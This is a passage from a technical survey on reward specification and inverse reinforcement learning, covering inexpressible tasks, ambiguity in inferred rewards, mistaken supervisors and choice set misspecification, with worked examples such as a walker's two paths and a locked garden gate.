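The first two values add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the last two. If both varied trips are optimal, neither repetitive trip can be worth more, and because the totals are equal, neither can be worth less. All four trips are therefore optimal. Letting the varied trips differ in value doesn't help if each must still beat both repetitive ones, because their total would then have to be higher. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help either.

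The table gives the value of one round trip under three reward functions, with γ = 0.9. For the third reward function, the state also records which path the walker took in the morning.

| Round trip | 1 for river out, 1 for hill back | 1 for every path | 1 for returning by the other path, with the way out recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| River out, hill back | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Hill out, river back | 0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
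| River both ways | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Hill both ways | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

If either varied trip will do, the designer can pick one and reward it, as the first reward function does. This works as long as nothing changes, but the same reward function makes the other varied trip the worst of the four. If a flood closes the river path in the mornings, the learner has to go out by the hill, and it then comes back by the hill as well, because that earns 0.9 instead of 0. It fails to vary its trip once its action set shrinks because the reward function doesn't capture that the two varied trips were equally good.

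Inverse reinforcement learning can also fail on this example. Suppose a learner watches the walker go out by the river on some days and by the hill on others, always returning by the other path. Any Markov reward that makes both habits optimal also makes it optimal to use the river path both ways. The learner may then use the river path both ways, which the walker never did and dislikes, even though the demonstrations were perfect and the learner had the right list of actions.

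### Telling the hard from the impossible

For small problems, Abel and colleagues give a procedure that either finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists. It turns the task into a set of linear inequalities, much like the condition that Ng and Russell derived for a single policy, and solves them with a standard method. When the task is given as a set of acceptable policies, the procedure only has to compare them with the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state.

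Abel and colleagues used this procedure to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. For each setting of a small environment, usually with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and counted how many a reward could express. In nearly every setting some were inexpressible, and the share rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. The walker's problem is therefore not an isolated case, but people don't choose their tasks at random, so we can't infer much from this about how often a real designer will run into it. They do give one natural example of an inexpressible task, which is to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

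The procedure needs a known, finite environment and a complete statement of the task. A grid of 12 squares with four possible moves in each has 4¹², or nearly 17 million, deterministic policies, and somebody has to specify which are acceptable. Someone who recognises good behaviour but can't define it would find this no easier than writing the reward. The procedure would have been more useful to the participants in Booth and colleagues' experiment, who knew what they wanted but chose the wrong numbers.

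### What it costs to remember

The walker's problem can be solved by having the state also record which path the walker took to the office. There are then two office states, one for each path, and the reward function can reward the walker for taking the other path home, as the last column of the table shows. Bowling and colleagues make the same point and credit a general way of building such states to Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*.

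Bowling and colleagues also explain what was wrong with the smaller state. They begin with preferences between histories (everything the agent observes and does) and ask when a Markov reward can represent them. It can do so exactly when the preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth of their own. In terms of a utility u, the fifth is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

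where t is a first step, A and B are two ways of continuing, and γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. A first step may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse it. The walker's preferences do reverse. After going out by the river, coming back by the hill is better than coming back by the river, and after going out by the hill it is worse. No choice of γ(t) between 0 and 1 gives the same difference opposite signs.

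If the preferences satisfy only the four standard axioms, some reward function still exists. Its reward after each step is the change in the utility of the agent's whole history so far. The reply is therefore right in principle, since a large enough memory removes the obstacle for any goal that meets those axioms. But this reward may depend on the entire history, and Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that an agent or designer with limited memory may be unable to compute it.

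Recording the last H steps can require on the order of (|S| + |A|)^H states, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, according to *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023). For the walker's two places and two paths, ten steps give 4¹⁰, or about a million. Often much less memory is enough. The walker needs to remember only one fact, and the same paper combines several objectives with different degrees of impatience by adding just one number to the state for each objective.

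A common compromise is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks relevant events and sets the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same four policies as the walker's problem and shows that a reward machine can rank the two varied ones above the others. A reward machine has a fixed number of internal states, so it can't keep an unlimited count. For example, its reward can't depend on how many times an agent has reached a state (*Reward Machines*, 2020).

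Someone also has to know which facts to record. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) describes a robot that should bring coffee only if someone has asked for it and nobody has served it yet. Designers usually add such facts to the state in advance, which requires them to know the rule behind the reward. The paper's algorithms instead try to work out the missing facts by comparing runs that earned a reward with runs that did not. This could help someone who feels that a walk was dull but hasn't noticed that the morning's path was the reason, though they would still have to reward the right walks.

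Another solution is to use more than one reward. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several reward signals together can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies. For example, one signal could count river paths and another could count hill paths, with a minimum for each. The agent then has to meet these minimums, which work more like rules than rewards, instead of maximising a single sum.

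### One reward for two environments

A reward function may also have to work in more than one environment. Abel and colleagues prove that two environments can each have a reward function that expresses a given task, even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

Their example resembles the guard robot's two rooms, except that the task now specifies the actions. The robot has to press button 1 in the left room and button 2 in the right room. In one building, button 1 keeps the robot where it is and button 2 sends it to the other room. A robot that does the task there ends up in the left room, so a higher reward for that room produces the intended behaviour. In another building, the buttons' effects are swapped, so a robot that does the task ends up in the right room. No single reward function on states can produce the intended behaviour in both buildings, because it would have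 to give each room a higher reward than the other.

The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state. A reward for pressing the correct button in each room would work in both buildings, although Abel and colleagues suspect that similar problems exist for richer kinds of reward. They conclude that a designer who is unsure which environment the agent will face may be unable to write a suitable reward.

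### A supervisor who is wrong about two switches

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, consider a designer who is mistaken rather than unsure. A robot can press one of two switches. Switch 1 leads to an unsafe end state and switch 2 to a safe one, and the robot can do nothing further in either. The designer wants the robot to reach the safe state but believes that switch 1 leads there.

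In this framework, a supervisor starts with expectations of a robot and writes a reward to bring them about. An expectation is a limit on the discounted number of times the robot visits certain states. For example, the robot should visit the unsafe state zero times and the safe state more than zero times.

- A reward function is *human-sufficient* if every policy that the supervisor thinks the robot might choose under it would meet all the expectations, given how the supervisor believes the world works.
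- A human-sufficient reward function is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's actual environment fails at least one expectation.

Their first theorem states that in some situations every human-sufficient reward function is misspecified. The switch example proves this. The supervisor falsely believes that pressing switch 1 is the only way to safety but otherwise reasons correctly, so they will accept a reward only if it makes pressing switch 1 the best choice. The robot then presses switch 1 and ends up in the unsafe state. A reward that favours switch 2 would have the intended effect, but the supervisor would reject it.

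In this case, at least one reward produces the intended behaviour, but the supervisor would not agree to any reward that does.

The proof relies on Mechergui and Sreedharan defining rewards on state-action pairs. The robot takes no action in the end states, so nobody can reward it for being in the safe one. If the supervisor could give 1 for the safe end state and 0 for the unsafe one, the robot would press switch 2, and the supervisor would approve of the reward while still believing that it leads to switch 1. More generally, if the supervisor wants the robot to reach one state and avoid certain others, a reward for the first and large enough penalties for the others work in both models of the world, provided the robot can do this in both.

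The supervisor's mistake therefore does harm because the reward is for a means, the switch, instead of the end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) finds a related problem in learned rewards. If people rate a state highly because of what it leads to, and a program treats the rating as the reward for being in that state, the program may pursue the state for its own sake. The paper proves that this leads to severe misalignment in a small constructed example, and argues that even slightly confusing means with ends can be enough. Directly rewarding ends avoids the problem, but a supervisor who can't define "safe" may have nothing to reward except the switch.

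The theorem also depends on the supervisor never learning the truth. Once someone explains that the switches are the other way round, the supervisor will accept a reward for switch 2, and that reward is not misspecified. A trial run would have the same effect if the unsafe state were simulated, or if the robot could recover from it. The error is more likely to last when the first mistake is irreversible, or when the supervisor can't see the result, as with the force of a robot's hand on a patient's arm. A supervisor may also have too many beliefs about a complicated machine for anyone to check them all.

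### The written reward as evidence

Mechergui and Sreedharan aim their theorem at methods that look for the one true reward behind whatever the designer wrote. The best known is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) to deal with designers' oversights. It uses the reward function the designer wrote, instead of behaviour, as evidence of what the designer wanted.

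The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

Here V is the value under the true reward of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. This is the Boltzmann formula again, where the choice set is all the reward functions the designer could have written.

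Suppose a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. The written reward is 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. It doesn't mention lava, because there is none on the training map. A true reward that penalises lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour on that map, so the written reward is equally good evidence for both. If the robot considered them equally likely before reading the written reward, it still does afterwards, so it remains uncertain about the value of lava if it later encounters some.

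Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their simulated robot plan for the worst of the rewards it considered plausible, so it went around the lava. On test maps where 5% of the squares were lava, it entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy measurements of each square, although all methods did much worse when the designer's reward used the output of a terrain classifier. The researchers acknowledge that planning for the worst has a drawback, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

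Inverse reward design allows for a designer who forgot about lava, but not for one who is wrong about what the robot's actions do. According to Mechergui and Sreedharan, their theorem rules out the method in such cases, because no single reward suits both the environment the designer imagines and the real one.

That seems too strong. If the program considers only rewards for pressing switches, it will indeed infer that the supervisor wants switch 1. But suppose it also considers a reward for reaching the safe state, and uses the supervisor's imagined world as the training environment. Both rewards explain what the supervisor wrote equally well, since switch 1 leads to safety in that world. In the real world, the two rewards favour different switches, so the robot would be unsure which to press and would have good reason to ask. The method fails here because the list of possible rewards is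 too narrow. Recent work still assumes a single true reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats the written reward as an approximation to it and defines both on outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. Under that definition, the supervisor could reward safety directly.

### Asking about states

Mechergui and Sreedharan try to recover the supervisor's expectations instead of a true reward. Their method handles expectations about which states the robot must visit and which it must avoid. It needs the written reward, a model of the real environment, and a model of the environment as the supervisor imagines it.

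1. In the imagined environment, the program finds every state that all optimal policies visit. Any state the supervisor wants the robot to visit must be among them.
2. It also finds every state that no optimal policy visits. Any state the supervisor wants the robot to avoid must be among these.
3. It looks for a policy that visits all of the first group and none of the second in the real environment. If there is one, the robot follows it.
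4. If there isn't, the program identifies states that stand in the way and asks the supervisor whether the robot really needs to visit or avoid them. It updates the two groups and tries again, until it finds a policy or establishes that it can't.

People reward intermediate steps as well as goals, and they might not penalize a bad state that they think the robot can't reach. The program therefore doesn't just look for high and low numbers in the written reward.

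With the two switches, the method needs no questions. In the world the supervisor imagines, the best policy reaches the safe state and never the unsafe one. The program looks for a policy that does the same in the real world and finds one that uses switch 2.

They tested the method on five kinds of grid world, in four sizes each. In every case, the simulated supervisor was wrong about something, such as where the obstacles were or which doors the robot could use. The table gives the averages for the largest grid of each kind, with the results of a modified version of inverse reward design for comparison.

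| Environment | Grid | Questions asked | Time in seconds | Expectations broken by modified inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddles | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The number of questions is small for grids with 81 to 144 squares. An earlier method that also asks questions solved none of the problems within 30 minutes. The comparison with inverse reward design is less informative because Mechergui and Sreedharan left out its central step, the inference over possible rewards, to save computing time. They instead gave positive rewards to the states in the first group and negative rewards to those in the second, and this version couldn't ask questions. Their own method breaks no expectations by design, because it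 accepts only policies that meet every remaining requirement, and the simulated supervisor always answered correctly.

The most demanding assumption is that the program already has an accurate model of the supervisor's beliefs. Mechergui and Sreedharan refer to other work on learning such beliefs, and *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) builds on their framework for users and agents whose models of a task differ. A program that has both models can also find where they differ, so it could tell the supervisor that the switches are the other way round. For two switches, that would be quicker than any inference. But in a large environment with hundreds of small differences, most of them irrelevant to the task, a person may find it easier to answer a dozen questions about particular states than to go through a full list of corrections.

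## Many reward functions explain the same behaviour

A person can get home by the road or by a footpath, and takes the road. A third route crosses a garden, but its gate is locked, so the person has never been able to take it. The table gives two reward functions for the three routes.

| Route | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Road | 2 | 2 |
| Footpath | 1 | 1 |
| Garden | 0 | 3 |

Rewards A and B both make the road the better of the person's two routes, so a learner with the same two routes takes the road whichever reward it infers. A learner that can also climb the gate takes the road under reward A but crosses the garden under reward B. If A is the person's true reward and the learner infers B, it crosses the garden and gets 0, when the road would have given it 2 and even the footpath would have been better. This can happen even though the person made no mistakes and the learner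 knew exactly which routes the person had.

Reward ambiguity means that many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Here, a thousand demonstrations of someone taking the road give the learner no more evidence about the garden's reward than one does, because the gate was locked every time. If the person is Boltzmann-rational and sometimes takes the footpath by mistake, the learner can roughly estimate how much better the road is, but still learns nothing about the garden. This ambiguity existed from the start but became harmful only when the action set changed.

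### When ambiguity does harm

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a general test for whether ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the evidence that a demonstrator with reward R would produce, given unlimited data, and let g(R) be whatever the learner will use the reward for, such as working out the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of reward functions,

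f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

In the example, f is the person's choice between the road and the footpath, which is the same under A and B. If g is the best of those two routes, it is also the same under both, but if g is the best of all three routes, g differs between A and B, so the evidence is too weak to determine g.

The reward is *partially identifiable* when even unlimited evidence leaves a group of possible reward functions instead of a single one. A learning program may return any function in the group, and which one it returns depends on how the program works, not on the demonstrator. Skalse and colleagues therefore describe the groups by listing the changes to a reward function that leave the evidence the same. Their results assume a finite environment and a demonstrator whose behaviour matches the learner's model.

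### Changes that cancel out

Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number is harmless in any environment, but adding a constant is harmless only in a task that never ends. If the agent can end the task, a bonus for every step gives it a reason to keep going.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Skalse and colleagues credit to work by Andrew Ng and others in 1999. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ by action a into

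R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The walker in the earlier example chose between a street and a park with a discount factor of 0.9. If the street has a potential of 5 and everything else has 0, the walker gets a bonus of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for stepping onto the street and loses 5 for stepping off it. The loss comes one step later, so its value at the crossroads is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, which cancels the bonus. The street route is still worth 8.10 and the park route 8.35.

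The same thing happens on any route, even if the transition probabilities change. Each state's potential is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent can't influence. A designer can therefore use potential shaping to give a learner hints without changing the task. If a driving program instead earns points for every moment in the middle of the lane, those points are never subtracted, so they can change the task.

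The guarantee requires the learner to use the same discount factor as the formula. A learner with the same rewards but a discount factor of 0.5 would get 4.5 for stepping onto the street and a later penalty worth only 2.5 after discounting, so it would be biased towards the street.

### Changes that cancel only on the old map

Other changes to the reward don't affect behaviour only because of how the environment happens to work. Suppose the walker's reward can depend on where a step leads. The true reward is 0.6 for every step that starts in the park. An alternative gives such a step 2.2 if it ends in the park and −1 if it ends at home. The park path winds, so the two endings are equally likely and the average reward is 0.6 in both cases. A perfect walker would therefore behave the same under either reward, as would a Boltzmann-rational one.

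Now someone straightens the path so that one step through the park leads home. Under the true reward, the park route is worth 0.9 × (0.6 + 9) = 8.64, more than the street. Under the alternative, it is worth only 0.9 × (−1 + 9) = 7.20, so a learner that inferred the alternative takes the street and gets 0.54 less under the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues prove that errors of this kind can be arbitrarily large. For any action in a state where the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones, and for any number, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and makes that number the action's expected reward in the new environment. In the park, the old behaviour fixes only the average of two numbers, but on the straight path only one of them counts. The proof works only for rewards that depend on where a step leads. A designer can avoid this result by assuming that rewards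 depend only on the state and action, but that assumption must be true of the demonstrator.

Even this assumption doesn't remove all the ambiguity that depends on the map. In the walker's town, the walker can get onto the street only by choosing the street route at the crossroads. A reward on states and actions can therefore have the same effect as the potential shaping above by adding 4.5 for choosing the street route and subtracting 5 for being on the street. Suppose roadworks then close the street, and anyone who tries it ends up back at the crossroads. The learner gets 4.5 for each attempt but never reaches the street, where it would lose 5. Under its inferred reward, trying the closed street forever is worth 45 and going home through the park is worth 8.35, so it never gets home.

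A demonstrator who always acts optimally leaves the most room. Skalse and colleagues show that R₂ then fits as well as the true reward R₁ if there is some function Ψ on states for which

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s),

with equality exactly when a is an optimal action under R₁. The average E runs over the possible next states s′. In other words, one can invent any value Ψ for each state and set the rewards so that the best actions achieve it and the others fall short by any amount. The condition assumes that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An action the demonstrator never takes must then be worse, which rules out the all-zero reward. The average uses the old transition probabilities and the inequality covers only the old actions, so the guarantee lapses when either changes.

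| Change to the reward | Best policy stays the same as long as |
|---|---|
| Multiplying by a positive number | No condition |
| Potential shaping of rewards that depend on where a step leads | The discount factor is the same |
| Potential shaping imitated by rewards on states and actions | The discount factor and transitions are the same |
| Moving reward between possible next states, with the same average | The transitions are the same |
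| Any other change that keeps the same actions optimal | The discount factor, transitions and actions are the same |
| Changing the reward of an action nobody can take | The action stays unavailable |

The demonstrator's mistakes can help narrow down the candidate reward functions. A perfect demonstrator always takes the road, whether the footpath is worth 1 or −50. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a reliability β of 1 takes the road 73% of the time if the road is better by 1, and 88% of the time if it is better by 2. If the learner knows β, it can work out how much better the road is from how often the demonstrator mistakenly takes the footpath.

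The same is true when people compare clips of behaviour. Under Skalse and colleagues' assumptions, unlimited comparisons by a judge whose errors follow the Boltzmann model determine the reward of every possible step exactly, while comparisons by a judge who never errs reveal only which clip is better. The result is fragile because it depends on the exact form of the errors and on odd comparisons, such as one between a single step and no step at all. Comparisons can also cover the garden, since someone can film a robot crossing it and ask the person about the clip.

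### Watching the same person somewhere else

Opening the gate and watching what the person does would also separate A from B. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies a learner that can choose the environments in which it watches an agent. The paper distinguishes two reasons why the learner can't identify a reward function. The first, called *representational*, is that the same preferences can be written with different numbers, as prices can be in dollars or cents. The second, called *experimental*, is that the agent's behaviour in the environments seen so far fits several different preferences.

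For rewards attached to states, they prove that two functions lead to the same best policies in every environment only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. This lets them rescale every reward function so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). For the road, footpath and garden, A becomes (1, 0.5, 0) and B becomes (0.5, 0, 1). These still differ, so A and B lead to different best policies in at least one environment. The original scale affects behaviour only when someone adds further rewards, as a teacher does by offering incentives.

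Observing the agent in more environments reduces experimental ambiguity. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. Only x may be rewarding, or a square y on the way may be rewarding too. The agent's behaviour in a second maze shows that y is rewarding. In a third, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which gives the learner some idea of how the two rewards compare.

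If the learner can set the transition probabilities however it likes, it can measure every reward as follows.

1. It pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. It finds the worst state in the same way.
2. In each remaining state, it offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α.
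3. It adjusts α until the agent is indifferent. On the scale from 0 to 1, the state's reward is then 1 − α.

Under reward A, the agent would be indifferent between the footpath and a 50/50 chance of the road or the garden. The learner can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε) for d states and an accuracy of ε. For 100 states and an accuracy of about a thousandth, two dozen environments would be enough.

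Amin and Singh accept that nobody has this much control. When a learner must choose from a limited set of environments, they propose picking the one guaranteed to eliminate the largest number of the remaining reward functions, whatever the agent does. They tested this on simulated mazes of 100 squares, in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best choice of maze and settings left an error of more than 5 on some square. After 25 mazes chosen by their method, the largest error averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The simulated agent always acted optimally, and the learner saw its whole policy in each maze.

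More recent work studies how few demonstrations are enough to resolve the ambiguity. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) point out that a robotics laboratory can easily change the weight or friction of an object but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. They cite earlier results that demonstrations in as few as two sufficiently different environments can be enough. The closed street shows why a second environment helps. The spurious bonus cancels out in the old town but not in the new one, where the inferred reward predicts that the walker will keep trying the street forever, while the real walker goes through the park.

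Their method measures how much the demonstrator's best behaviour in an environment would change if one part of the reward changed slightly. Where the behaviour wouldn't change at all, as with the garden behind its locked gate, no number of demonstrations in that environment helps. The amount of change depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know yet, so the learner first goes through all the available environments in turn. Once it has a rough estimate of the reward, it asks for demonstrations where they would add most to what it knows.

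Villin and colleagues prove that the value the learner loses in the worst of the available environments falls roughly as 1/n after n rounds, and that this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method needed as little as a fifth of the demonstrations that other methods needed. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how reliable the demonstrator is. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain however many demonstrations the learner sees. For example, if the gate is locked in every available environment, the learner can't find out the reward for reaching the garden.

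### Learning from corrections

Usually a learner can't choose its environments and has to take tasks as they come. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), consider a learner that works for the same person on one task after another. The person has a hidden reward function θ that is the same in every task and covers things like safety, law and courtesy. Each task adds a known reward R, and the person wants the learner to maximise θ + R. In their example, R rewards a car for parallel parking even if it boxes in the neighbouring cars, and θ penalises boxing them in.

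Each round has four steps.

1. The learner receives a task, including its transition probabilities and its reward R.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. If the policy falls short of the best one by no more than a tolerance ε, measured by θ + R, the person accepts it.
4. Otherwise the round counts as a mistake, and the person demonstrates the best policy.

Suppose the learner has to learn only how much the person minds it crossing gardens. The true number is −0.8. The learner starts with a range of −1 to 1 and guesses the middle, 0. In the first task, a shortcut through a garden earns 0.5, so the learner proposes it. By the person's reward the shortcut is worth 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the person objects and shows the learner the road. The range is now −1 to 0 and the guess is −0.5. In the second task, the shortcut earns 0.6, so the learner proposes it and the person objects again. The range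 is now −1 to −0.5 and the guess is −0.75. From then on, the learner proposes a garden only if the shortcut earns more than 0.75, so it can never again be wrong by more than 0.05, which is within the tolerance of 0.1.

With d unknown numbers, the range becomes an ellipsoid in d dimensions and the learner acts on its centre. Every mistake rules out at least half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the rest. The volume shrinks each time by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))). It can't shrink forever, because the method never rules out reward functions very close to the true one. Amin and colleagues conclude that the learner makes at most

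2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

mistakes, or on the order of d² log(d/ε), even if an adversary picks the tasks. For ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, this is a little over 1,000. They also prove that an adversary can force any learner into a number of mistakes on the order of d log(1/ε), so a better method could at most save a factor of about d. By contrast, a learner that chooses its own tasks can pin down θ after a number of demonstrations on the order of log(1/ε), however many states there are, because it can run a separate binary search on every state in the same task.

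The bounds depend on strong assumptions. They assume that θ never changes, that its entries lie between −1 and 1, and that the learner knows every task's transition probabilities. They also assume that the person demonstrates perfectly and notices every policy that falls short by more than ε. People can't always notice such shortfalls when they judge a robot from a video. Amin and colleagues reply that a shortfall the person doesn't notice arguably shouldn't count as a mistake. That is reasonable when the task is a matter of taste, but not when an unnoticed mistake could injure someone, such as a robot pressing too hard on a patient's arm.

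They relax one of these assumptions by letting the person show single runs instead of whole policies. The person then has to start from the state where the learner went wrong, since a run from the beginning might never reach it. The learner averages over batches of such runs, and the bound grows to roughly d²/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors.

A bound on the number of mistakes also doesn't limit when they happen. If every task resembles the last, the learner soon does everything right by repeating what it has seen, but it hasn't identified θ. It might complete a thousand tasks without an objection and then cross the first unlocked garden it encounters. This matters if the person can object only after the learner has acted, as in the version with single runs. In the basic protocol, the person reviews a proposed policy first, so a mistake only requires a correction.

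### Fitting the demonstrations and doing the task

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that if a learner can't choose its environments and has no one to correct it, it should stop looking for the reward function that best fits the demonstrations. They adapt Abel and colleagues' definition of a task as a set of acceptable policies and a partial ranking. A reward function is *task-aligned* if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one.

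Whether a reward fits the data does not determine whether it is task-aligned. Suppose the road and the footpath are both acceptable and the garden is not. Reward B fits the person's behaviour perfectly but is not task-aligned. Another reward, C, gives the road 1, the footpath 2 and the garden 0. It fits badly, because the person took the road, but it is task-aligned, and a learner that maximises it does something acceptable.

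Zhou and Li therefore keep a set of candidate reward functions. They include a reward function if the learner's best policy under it beats the demonstrations by no more than a chosen margin. A, B and C all qualify with a margin of 1. The learner looks for the policy whose largest *regret* across the set is smallest, where regret is the gap between a policy's score and the best possible score under the same reward function.

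| Route | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Footpath | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Garden | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The road has the smallest worst-case regret, so the learner stays out of the garden without finding out which reward is true. For larger problems, the method trains two policies and a reward function together. One policy is the learner's. The other is trained to score as high as possible under the current reward function, and the method adjusts that function to widen the gap between the two policies' scores.

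If the margin is too small, the set may contain no task-aligned reward function, and if it is too large, no policy does well under every reward function in the set. A margin of 0 would exclude B, but only because the method compares the demonstrations with everything the learner can do, as if the person had rejected the garden. Zhou and Li prove that the method finds an acceptable policy if the set contains task-aligned reward functions and some policy has low enough regret under every reward function in the set. Nobody can check these conditions without knowing the task, so Zhou and Li suggest starting with a strict margin and adjusting it according to the results.

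In one test, the programs learned from ten demonstrations in one simulated maze, then had to practise and succeed in three mazes with different layouts. The method outperformed three standard ways of learning from demonstrations. When the maze stayed the same, it also learned faster than the methods it built on, even with only one demonstration. Another test used four simulated robots that learned from fixed recordings. Adding the method to an existing one raised the average score over four runs from 81 to 93 for one robot and from 113 to 121 for another, but made little difference for the third and none for the fourth. The maze transfer test supports the argument about ambiguity most directly. The gains in unchanged environments could also come from the extra practice runs that a second policy provides.

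### Rewards inferred from language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model fitted to people's judgements scores the language model's answers. Several research groups have tried to infer the reward from the trained model. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The reward came from a toxicity classifier, so they could compare the reward function they inferred with the true one.

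They looked for a reward function that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above the original models' toxic outputs for the same prompts. The inferred functions classified text as toxic or not with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. This was slightly better than the true reward function used in training, so the inferred functions can't be the same as it. New models trained on the inferred rewards still performed as well as or better than the earlier ones on toxicity tests. By Zhou and Li's standard that is a success, although the researchers already knew what the original training was for and used this to choose the pairs.

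*IR³* (2026) describes a method that needs no such labels. The method assumes that training multiplies the probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If training makes one answer three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by log 6, or about 1.8. The method learns the reward function by picking out the trained model's answer from several by the original model. Adding the same number to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change their probabilities, so the method can't determine whether one prompt's answers are better overall than another's. The paper acknowledges that several reward functions can lead to the same trained model.

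*Learning from Failures* (2025) claims to reduce this ambiguity by including failures in what the program learns from, where earlier methods treated all pairs of answers alike. This may well help a program choose among the reward functions that fit. But if two reward functions rank every pair the same way, no weighting of the pairs can separate them. Telling them apart requires new pairs, for instance from prompts where the two functions would rank the answers differently.

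## What happens when the learner is wrong about the demonstrator's options

In the locked garden example, the learner knew exactly which routes the person could take, and was only unsure which of several rewards explained the person's behaviour. A learner that is wrong about the person's options can instead become confident in a false reward, and further demonstrations can make it more confident.

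Freedman and colleagues call this error *choice set misspecification* and introduce it with the example of a shopper. A supermarket sells two packets of peanuts. One is expensive and has flashy packaging, while the other is cheap and plain and contains more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes she considered both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

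Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses. If she "likes flashy", the flashy packet has a reward of 1 and the plain one 0. If she "likes value", the rewards are the other way round. With a reliability β of 1, the Boltzmann formula gives

P(buys flashy | likes flashy) = e / (e + 1) = 0.73

P(buys flashy | likes value) = 1 / (e + 1) = 0.27

One purchase therefore raises the probability that she likes flashy packaging from 50% to 73%, and three purchases raise it to 95%.

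Her true choice set contains only the flashy packet. With that set, the formula gives her purchase a probability of 1 under both hypotheses, so the robot's belief in each stays at 50% however often she buys it. The choice set has to leave out any option a person never considers, even one within reach, because it affects their behaviour no more than an option that doesn't exist.

The Boltzmann model allows only for random mistakes, which average out over many purchases. The shopper's mistake doesn't average out, because she misses the same packet every time. Assuming that she is more reliable makes the inference worse. At β = 2, the robot assigns 88% probability to the wrong conclusion after a single purchase.

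### Five kinds of wrong choice set

The learner can detect that its assumed choice set is wrong if the demonstrator does something outside that set. Freedman and colleagues recommend that the learner then fall back on some safe behaviour. They therefore concentrate on cases where the demonstrator's choice is in both the true set and the assumed one.

Each case has a label made up of a letter and a number. The letter depends on which option has the highest true reward among those in the demonstrator's actual set and the learner's assumed set. It is A if the demonstrator had that option and B if only the assumed set contains it. The number is 1 if the assumed set lacks some of the demonstrator's options and adds none, 2 if it contains all of them and some extra ones, and 3 if it lacks some and adds others. There is no B1, because in case 1 the assumed set contains only options the demonstrator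 had.

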